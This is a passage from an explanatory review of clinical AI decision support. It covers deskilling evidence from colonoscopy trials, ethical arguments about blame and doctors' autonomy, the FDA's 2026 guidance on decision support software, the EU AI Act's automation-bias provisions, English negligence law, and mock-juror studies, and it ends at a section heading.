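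Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

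The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. But the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient. He also doubts that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

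The doctors' workload may have risen less than those figures imply, because they cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. These increased mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from the waiting list. The doctors could therefore have replaced screening procedures with diagnostic ones without doing nearly twice as much work. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

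The change could also have brought in patients with fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the procedure in 37% of cases. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics had AI. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a loss of unaided skill does not easily explain it, whereas a faster pace or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

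van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favourable reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. Their reading fits a drop in unaided detection, but the Polish study did not show that the doctors had improved at anything else. In reply to this and other letters, three of the study's authors described it as designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

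The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such effect in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

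| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | Without AI, after its introduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse without AI at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the Polish result was different, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish doctors had merely got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark growths, that habit might disappear once they stopped using it.

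The Norwegian results do not rule out deskilling either. AI did not clearly help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Looking for growths on a screen is very different from a GP consultation. Cancer prompts appeared so rarely in the ERICA practices that GPs still had plenty of chances to form their own view. A tool that comments on every visit, such as AI Consult, gives clinicians far fewer chances. van de Sande and colleagues recommend holding regular sessions with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. Penda could do this without lengthening visits, because AI Consult can run silently, as it did for half the clinicians in the 2025 rollout.

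## Ethical arguments about autonomy and responsibility

A clinician who follows wrong advice without checking it usually has to answer for the decision, even if her timetable gave her no chance to check. Several ethicists think this is unfair. Adapted to short consultations, their argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a decision only if she could have judged whether it was right.
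2. Judging an algorithm's advice takes time and information.
3. Clinicians in short consultations often have too little of one or both.
4. Employers, regulators and software companies still treat the clinician as the person who decides.
5. So when the advice is wrong, the blame falls on someone who had no real control over the decision.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The idea of a *moral crumple zone* draws heavily on accidents involving machines other than clinical algorithms. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure that she could only partly control.

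One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and the gauge operators relied on misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

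Elish's other main example is less clear-cut. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the plane crashed four minutes and 20 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she thinks automation had left them badly prepared, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems. If she is right, having a few minutes to overrule an algorithm may be of little use to clinicians who seldom have to form a view without it.

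The person closest to an accident does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. A missed cancer in general practice also tends to come to light slowly, but the patient's record may show which GP closed the prompt. Elish studied a few famous accidents, mainly through press coverage and official reports, so her work does not show how often clinicians take the blame for software.

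In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability for AI as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Most systems let the clinician either accept a recommendation or replace it with her own decision. For example, software might recommend insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Yet under NHS England guidance, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

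Some doctors expect to be blamed if they trust a machine's assessment and the patient comes to harm. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study, a psychiatrist imagined a colleague trusting a machine's assessment of a patient, who then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault."

### Could the clinician have judged the advice?

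*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) holds a person morally responsible for a consequence only if she was free to act otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. A clinician can foresee that an algorithm will sometimes be wrong, but not which of its answers will be wrong. This puts her in what Smith and colleagues call a no-win dilemma. The developer tells her that the system can detect things she cannot, and also that she must double-check it. She is at fault if she follows bad advice or rejects good advice, and she may have no way to tell which is which.

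As stated, though, the premise excuses too much. A GP who cannot judge a cancer prompt before her patient leaves may be able to judge it that evening, after reading his old letters, and phone him the next day. A fairer test would be whether she could have judged the advice or safely put off the decision. Surgeons treating a bleeding patient can do neither, but GPs can often put off the decision. An earlier choice may also matter, since a partner who sets her own appointment lengths is more responsible for her lack of time than a salaried colleague.

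The second premise holds only for some advice, since a doctor can check an allergy warning in seconds. For advice that takes longer to check, Janhonen and colleagues propose that the software is substituting for the clinician's decision, whatever its maker calls it, if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation "within a reasonable clinical time frame". They add that pressure to be productive can push clinicians into using a tool as a substitute even if its maker intended it only as support.

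Smith and colleagues are more worried about systems that nobody can scrutinise, however much time they have. Lack of transparency needs a different remedy from lack of time, because longer appointments would give the GP control over advice that she could check if she had the time, but not over advice from a model whose workings are hidden from her.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, set a less demanding standard for judging advice. A doctor needs good evidence that the tool helps patients and enough information to tell whether the patient in front of her might be an exception, but she does not have to understand how the software reached every recommendation. This standard is more realistic in a ten-minute consultation because other people can test the tool beforehand. It also means that a doctor can have real control over a decision without being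 able to reproduce the software's calculation.

Lack of time can matter even when a mistake is obvious. Smith and colleagues describe an experimental system that was never used on patients. It learned from hospital records that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was because hospitals treated such patients intensively, so sending them home as low-risk could have killed them. Smith and colleagues think that if a doctor on a crowded winter ward had followed the system, she and the developer could plausibly have shared the blame. A doctor should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and remembering this takes no time, but the developer could have foreseen that some tired doctors would not stop to think.

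The third premise is true of many clinics, though the Pakistani trial suggests that clinicians can miss an AI's errors even when they are not especially rushed. The argument is therefore strongest when the advice is slow to check, the decision cannot wait and the clinician did not set the timetable.

### Tests, consent and shared blame

One reply is that clinicians have always relied on tests they cannot check. A GP who reads a blood count cannot inspect the laboratory's machine, yet this reliance is widely accepted. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, few people would blame the GP for trusting the result. She can rely on the test because the laboratory is responsible for its quality. The comparison therefore supports letting clinicians use algorithms they cannot check, as long as they are not held solely responsible for the errors.

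A blood count leaves the doctor to decide what to do, whereas a recommendation to refer already proposes what to do. Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts what would happen under each treatment and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. They liken this to the automated reading of heart tracings, which doctors have long used without seeing how it works. Smith and colleagues are less convinced that the format makes much difference, because a doctor who cannot check a probability may rely on it as heavily as on a recommendation.

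Relying on a test can also seriously harm patients without any individual doctor being careless. Janhonen and colleagues recall that doctors once used radiation to shrink babies' thymus glands because they believed that enlarged glands caused sudden infant death. Their idea of a normal gland came from dissections of poor people's children, whose glands had shrunk through illness and malnutrition. The treated babies' glands were usually healthy, and the radiation greatly raised their risk of thyroid and breast cancer. A doctor reading one baby's X-ray had little chance of discovering the mistake, even with an hour to spare, because finding it required examining the data behind the standard.

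Another reply is that clinicians accept responsibility when they choose to use the software. This is fairly persuasive for GPs who find their own chatbots, but much weaker when a prompt appears unasked. Smith and colleagues describe a clinician whose hospital has bought a system on the advice of a national body, whose insurer expects her to use it and whose patient has asked for it. She may be free to refuse in theory, but refusing would be hard to defend. An employer can also discourage clinicians from overruling the software without forbidding it, as Penda could by ranking them on unresolved alerts.

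Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is blamed even if the patient is compensated, because a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and health even when her employer pays, and because companies have less reason to make their products safe if clinicians always take the blame. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors often cope with having harmed a patient by learning from the mistake, which they may find impossible if nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

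Smith and colleagues want developers, clinicians and health institutions to share responsibility in proportion to what each contributed to the harm, and to agree on the criteria for dividing it before anyone uses the system. Clinicians could not blame the software whenever something went wrong, and a doctor who followed an obviously dangerous recommendation would still be at fault.

The proposal needs more detail about employers when clinicians are short of time. A company can make its software more accurate and easier to check, but it does not decide how many patients a GP sees in a morning. If a practice introduces a tool that needs two minutes of checking without changing its appointments, it has helped to cause any errors that follow. Sharing responsibility also creates a risk that each party will assume another is doing the checking. Agreeing in advance who checks what would reduce that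 risk.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a tool, because software cannot make ethical judgements. Even if that is right, the software's developers and the managers who bought it can make such judgements, so the clinician need not bear all the responsibility.

### Why a doctor's freedom to decide matters

Funer and Wiesing defend professional autonomy as a means of serving the patient's health and wishes. Patients may make choices about their own lives for any reason or none, they argue, but "a doctor does not have the right to arbitrariness." They treat conscientious objection, such as refusing to perform an abortion, as a separate matter that AI does not affect.

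One argument for doctors' autonomy is that patients want different things. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early system for choosing cancer treatments, sorted the options into green, amber and red and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. Some people with advanced cancer would rather have comfort than extra months of treatment. Their doctor could still raise this after seeing the ranking, but the options would already be ordered by priorities that were not the patient's.

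Knowing what an algorithm is designed to achieve is not enough to judge whether its advice suits a patient. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who will accept chemotherapy if it lets her live to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm designed to maximise length of life might seem to suit her, but it could recommend palliative care because it predicts that chemotherapy would not keep her alive long enough. Unless it gives that reason, neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether the advice fits what she wants.

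*Owning Decisions* (2024) makes a related distinction between disagreeing with a system about facts and disagreeing about values. Software can get every fact right and still weigh them differently from the person using it. Even a simple referral threshold involves values. If we ignore the cost to the health service, referring a patient is worthwhile when:

risk of cancer × benefit of referral if she has it > (1 − risk of cancer) × harm of referral if she does not

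A 3% risk threshold for referral makes sense if the benefit of referring someone who has the disease is about 32 times the harm of referring someone who does not (97 ÷ 3). For a patient who finds the tests twice as burdensome as most people, the threshold should be nearly 6%. A GP who does not refer her at 4% may therefore still accept the software's estimate of her risk.

Doctors also need freedom to deal with unusual cases. Software can use only what somebody has measured and recorded, and it may work badly for people if its training data included few patients like them. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient who has trouble walking. An algorithm might classify him as well enough to go home and have physiotherapy there because it has no record that he lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse or doctor can find this out by asking him.

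Trust is another reason to preserve doctors' autonomy, provided they think about the recommendations they receive. A doctor who has thought about a recommendation can explain it, discuss alternatives and respond to the patient's worries. Janhonen and colleagues warn that a doctor who has adopted a suggestion uncritically may be unable to do any of these.

Funer and Wiesing say that autonomy requires more than freedom from interference. The doctor must have enough information about the AI tool, the skill to combine its advice with the patient's wishes, and working conditions that let her choose. They warn that if a clinic adopts AI while short of staff and time, doctors may be unable to review its advice. Fear of legal consequences could also lead doctors to treat its recommendations almost as commands.

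Software can also strengthen a doctor's autonomy. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (2025) reviews earlier research. Five of the studies it covers reported concerns that AI would reduce doctors' freedom in clinical decisions, and four reported ways it might increase that freedom. Some reported both. The benefits applied particularly to less experienced doctors, as AI might make them more certain of their decisions or alert them to options they had not considered. Good software may give more real choice to a young GP who would otherwise refer every doubtful case to a specialist.

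### When the algorithm is better

If autonomy is valuable only because it helps patients, doctors should give some of it up when something else helps patients more. Funer and Wiesing accept this. They say a doctor has no right to ignore AI support where it leads to better decisions for a patient, although she may reject a particular recommendation if she has reasons to think it is wrong for that patient.

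In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss Bjerring and Busch's view that a doctor who cares about the truth should align her verdict with that of a superior AI. Bjerring and Busch do not welcome this conclusion, because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine.

Suppose that software gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases and a GP in 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the software will be right in 18 of those. A GP who always overrules the software will be right in only eight, so her patients would do better if she gave up her freedom to overrule it.

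They would do better still if she overruled the software only when she had relevant information it lacked. She might do so in eight cases and be right in six, which would raise the total from 90 correct decisions to 94. But to recognise those cases she has to find out about things like an old ulcer or a flight of stairs, and a GP who has no time to ask will lose most of the benefit. The case for deference is therefore stronger in a rushed clinic than in an unhurried one, which is a difficulty for anyone defending the autonomy of hurried doctors.

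Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. Wherever tools perform well in practice, the first objection will weaken but the second will still hold, because even a perfect estimate of a patient's cancer risk would not show how much she minds the tests.

They also warn against assuming that a human override is always safe. Their example is the Alton Towers theme park in England, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system in 2015 and five people were seriously injured. They found little research on patients harmed because a doctor wrongly overruled a correct AI. The reviews of Penda's alerts give some idea of the problem, since clinicians there often did not follow sound advice or followed only part of it.

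Variation between doctors is another reason not to treat autonomy as good in itself. If one GP refers a patient whom a colleague would not have referred, the difference may reflect something the first GP learned about the patient, but it may equally reflect the colleague's mood or how late the colleague is running. Funer and Wiesing count patients' characteristics, preferences and abilities as good reasons for treating them differently, but not financial incentives or flaws in the doctor's reasoning.

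Janhonen and colleagues point out that software performs consistently from day to day and could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of attention. But it can also repeat the same mistake for everyone, or for everyone in a particular group. They cite a study in which an approved algorithm for reading mammograms was 45% more likely to raise a false alarm for Black patients than for white ones. Doctors' prejudices can be just as harmful, but they vary, so a patient has some chance of seeing a doctor without them.

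### What to do when clinician and software disagree

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a *rule of disagreement*. If an AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor must ask another doctor. Two doctors can explain their reasoning to each other and share responsibility for the outcome, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI cannot do as equals.

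In the made-up example, the rule improves accuracy if the second GP is also right 80% of the time and makes unrelated errors:

| Policy | Correct decisions per 100 | Second opinions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The GP always follows her own view | 80 | 0 |
| The GP always follows the software | 90 | 0 |
| A second GP settles disagreements | 93 | 26 |

With 30 suggestions a day, the GP would need about eight second opinions. At five minutes each, these would take roughly 39 minutes of her colleague's time and lead to just under one more correct decision a day than always following the software. The gain would be smaller if the two GPs tended to make the same mistakes. A practice could find time for this when cancer is possible, but hardly for every blood-pressure tablet, and a clinician who works alone may have nobody to ask.

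The rule also assumes that the doctor has already made a diagnosis. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that doctors might look at the software's answer first and fit their own to it. They suggest designing systems to respond only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, or appealing to doctors' ethics. Neither would help the GP in the knee consultation much, because she has no opinion about bowel cancer until the prompt appears. If she accepts the prompt, there is no disagreement to trigger the rule.

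In their reply, *Agree to disagree* (2022), Jongsma and Sand question why only disagreement should require justification. A doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong, as they would be in two of the 100 cases in the example. Pozzi and colleagues, a group that includes Jongsma and Sand, cite later work that calls this *false confirmation* and warns that it can make doctors overconfident. A practice could guard against it by reviewing a small random sample of agreements after the clinic has finished, which would not lengthen any consultation.

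Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any single rule can handle every disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old man with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. Asking a colleague could delay urgent treatment and might produce a third recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues suggest finding out why the doctor and the software disagree. The doctor may have evidence that the software lacks, may weigh the same evidence differently, or may know that the patient particularly fears another bleed. She might then settle on a short course of treatment, which neither she nor the software had proposed at first.

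A compromise between the GP's plan and the software's can be worse than either. But asking why they disagree is useful even in a short appointment. A GP can consider in a few seconds whether she knows something the software does not. If she does, she has a reason to overrule it and can record that reason in one line. Otherwise, she has little reason to close the prompt other than lack of time.

### Two minutes left

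Suppose a woman of 71 has come about her blood pressure, and the GP has two minutes left. A prompt puts her risk of bowel cancer at 4% and recommends an urgent referral. When the GP mentions the hospital, the woman says she does not want to go. She looks after her husband, who has dementia, and she found an earlier bowel examination very painful.

A GP who believes in deferring to better software should recommend the referral but can do no more, because the woman is entitled to refuse. A GP who puts her own judgement first might close the prompt and respect the refusal. But the woman has not yet been told that the referral is about cancer, so she does not know what she is refusing. A GP who is running late has a motive to accept her first refusal as final.

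The rule of disagreement gives no guidance here, because the GP may agree with the software. Pozzi and colleagues' approach is more helpful because it leads the GP to ask why the woman is refusing. If she thinks she is too well to have cancer, she needs information. If she cannot leave her husband, she may need somebody to sit with him. If she dreads the examination twice as much as most people do, a threshold of nearly 6% would suit her, so declining at a 4% risk could be sensible.

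In two minutes, the GP can tell the patient that the software estimates her chance of bowel cancer at about one in 25, that finding it early would make treatment easier, and that she can do a stool test at home first. The GP can then arrange to phone her later in the week. This fits Funer and Wiesing's idea of what a doctor's freedom is for, because the GP has adapted the software's advice to the patient without dropping it. The call also moves the harder part of the conversation to a time when both of them can think, if the practice has a free appointment for it.

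If the woman is found to have cancer eight months later, who is to blame depends on what happened in between. A GP who closed the prompt without mentioning cancer could not fairly blame lack of time, since one sentence would have been enough. If the GP arranged the call and the practice cancelled it because no doctor was free, most of the responsibility lies with whoever runs the practice. If the true risk was 15% and the software showed 4% because of a programming error, the developer should bear much of the responsibility, because the GP could not have found the error in two minutes. And if the woman understood the risk and chose to stay with her husband, there may be nobody to blame.

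## How regulation and liability law treat a hurried clinician

American law regulates some clinical algorithms as medical devices and leaves others alone. The line between them depends partly on whether the clinician has time to check the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
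2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria can be a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA publishes nonbinding guidance on how it interprets the criteria, so companies know what to expect.

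### From the third criterion to the fourth

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software met the third criterion only if, among other things, its maker did not intend it to support time-critical decisions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the reasoning: the more automated the software and the more urgent the decision, the more likely the software is to replace the clinician's judgement, and the more prone she may be to automation bias.

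The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and lawyers disagreed about what had changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reported that the agency had backed away from both factors, which would free more software from regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* said that the agency had moved them to the fourth criterion. An analysis in the National Law Review also described the new wording there, but said that the third criterion still mentioned time-critical decisions and suggested that this was an oversight.

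The FDA deleted that reference when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. Under the current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review" the basis for the advice. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, confirmed this reading in a public presentation in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

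Software has to meet all four criteria, but which of them mentions time matters because of another change in the same revision. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that supports a time-critical decision does not qualify, because it fails the fourth criterion, whereas giving a single recommendation fails only the third. For example, the FDA will not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours.

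The guidance states as a fact that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, and cites a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Later experiments with clinicians gave less clear results. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists relied more on AI under a countdown, but this did not lead them to make more wrong decisions. In Mastrianni's, trauma clinicians mostly ignored advice that came late. The rule does not depend on the claim, because a clinician without enough time cannot review the basis for a recommendation, whether she then follows it or ignores it.

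### Is a ten-minute visit time-critical?

A routine ten-minute visit is almost certainly not time-critical in the FDA's sense, because the FDA's examples depend on how urgent the patient's condition is, never on how long the appointment lasts. Software that warns of sepsis or a stroke is time-critical, but software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or a surgical referral is not. It would be if the patients had acute pain from an injury. A bowel cancer prompt leads to a test or referral over days or weeks, so it would not be time-critical either, even if the GP has six minutes left and still has to examine the patient's knee.

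The FDA's reason for excluding urgent decisions, that the clinician lacks time to review the advice, also applies to this GP. But the guidance assumes that she has enough time. In its model examples of exempt software, the user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. A developer can write this in good faith about a tool that most customers will use in ten-minute appointments.

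Other parts of the fourth criterion could help her more. The FDA recommends that software identify the information it used, flag anything missing and put the details most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the user. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is not time-critical but still counts as a device, partly because it does not show which variables most influenced its recommendations. A cancer prompt that showed only "3%" would have the same fault. If it also showed the low blood count and its date, the GP could see in seconds whether the result was years old.

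In the guidance, the FDA also asks for a plain description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm. A GP reading 250 words a minute would need four minutes to read a 1,000-word description, but she could read it once, before she first used the tool. The checks specific to each patient use up her appointment time. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice. Running those tests in ten-minute appointments, with patients who had come about something else, would show whether the exemption's central assumption holds, but the FDA does not ask for this in the guidance.

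### What the EU AI Act says about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

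Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act names no other, although the people overseeing AI are probably prone to several. Alert fatigue, for example, can lead a doctor to dismiss a correct warning, and reminding her not to trust the software too much would hardly help.

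Awareness may not reduce automation bias much either. The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did much worse when the advice was flawed. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly rather than only require awareness of it. They want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

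As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, automation bias arises from the organisation and the individual as well as from the design of the software, but the Act requires only the provider to enable awareness of it. The hospital or practice, which the Act calls the deployer, sets the doctor's workload. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", but it does not list time. A doctor could argue that support must include enough time to check, but nobody can test that argument until the requirement applies.

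### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment falls in the second group, because European device law requires an outside body to assess it.

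Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A simple risk score could stay exempt for years, while a tool built on an LLM may lose its exemption sooner because developers often replace the underlying model.

Medical devices could still become exempt from Article 14. The July regulation requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that the trade body campaigned for the Act's requirements to be implemented through device law alone, and that the legislators refused. But the law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission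 proposal from December 2025 that would limit how far the Act applies to medical devices. Article 14 would then no longer bind their makers directly.

Clinics in the EU must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking account of the setting in which they use it. The July regulation weakened this duty, which used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

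### Following wrong advice and overruling right advice

The patient with the sore knee lives in England, where the AI Act does not apply. If careless treatment harms him, he can sue for negligence. He has to show that the clinician owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the required standard, and that this caused his injury. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor meets the standard if she acts in line with a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that their opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Both cases are much older than today's AI, so any account of how courts will apply them to it is partly prediction.

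A GP who follows wrong advice from software cannot simply blame the software. If she signs a pre-filled dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, a court would ask whether a responsible GP would have signed it. The answer is probably no if the kidney result was on the same screen. If a hidden programming error made a cancer risk of 15% appear as 4%, she would have a much better defence, and the patient would do better to pursue the developer or whoever bought the software.

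Overruling correct advice can also be lawful. A GP who closes a cancer prompt after reading a letter that explains the patient's low blood count has probably met the standard of care, even if the patient turns out to have a tumour. She would struggle to defend closing the prompt without reading it, because few doctors would call that responsible practice, and the software's log may show that she closed it after one second.

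A patient might lose a claim even when the doctor was negligent. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's estimated chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

English courts make some allowance for haste. In *Wilsher*, a 1986 case about a premature baby, one appeal judge said that courts should not lightly find negligence when an emergency forces a doctor to do too many things at once. That helps a doctor in a sudden crisis more than a GP whose appointments are always too short, because the GP or her practice could predict the problem and plan for it.

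The courts are stricter about how doctors talk to patients. In *Montgomery* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about a treatment's important risks and about reasonable alternatives, and said that even "more hurried" doctors must pause for this discussion. A GP who let the 71-year-old woman refuse a hospital referral without mentioning cancer could not use having only two minutes left as a defence.

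When software prompts a doctor to consider cancer, fear of being sued favours following the advice, because a missed cancer is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary referral. The same fear discourages doctors from following the software when it recommends something unusual. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that American law generally protects doctors who provide standard care. The safest course for doctors would therefore be to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, even when its unusual advice is better.

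### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested that prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults, because juries decide many American malpractice cases. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every scenario. Participants then judged the doctor's liability.

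When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection. Participants seemed to give doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, so a doctor who did only one gained less. The researchers concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may encourage them to use it.

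In a second experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 American adults judge a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed (%) | Lung cancer (%) |
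|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56 | 65 |
| The AI missed it too | 50 | 64 |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses disease | 34 | 56 |
| The AI found it | 73 | 79 |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false | 49 | 73 |

When the radiologist overruled an AI that turned out to be right, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when the radiologist didn't use AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist reduced that share little or not at all.

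Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, blame fell by only six points, which could easily be due to chance. Most cancer prompts concern patients who do not have cancer, and a jury that knew this might judge the GP less harshly for closing one.

Neither experiment tested whether jurors excuse a doctor who was short of time. Participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. English judges usually decide negligence claims without a jury. But doctors may respond to how they expect a court to rule, and these results give a doctor who fears a lawsuit a reason to agree with the software.

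### What professional bodies ask of doctors and employers

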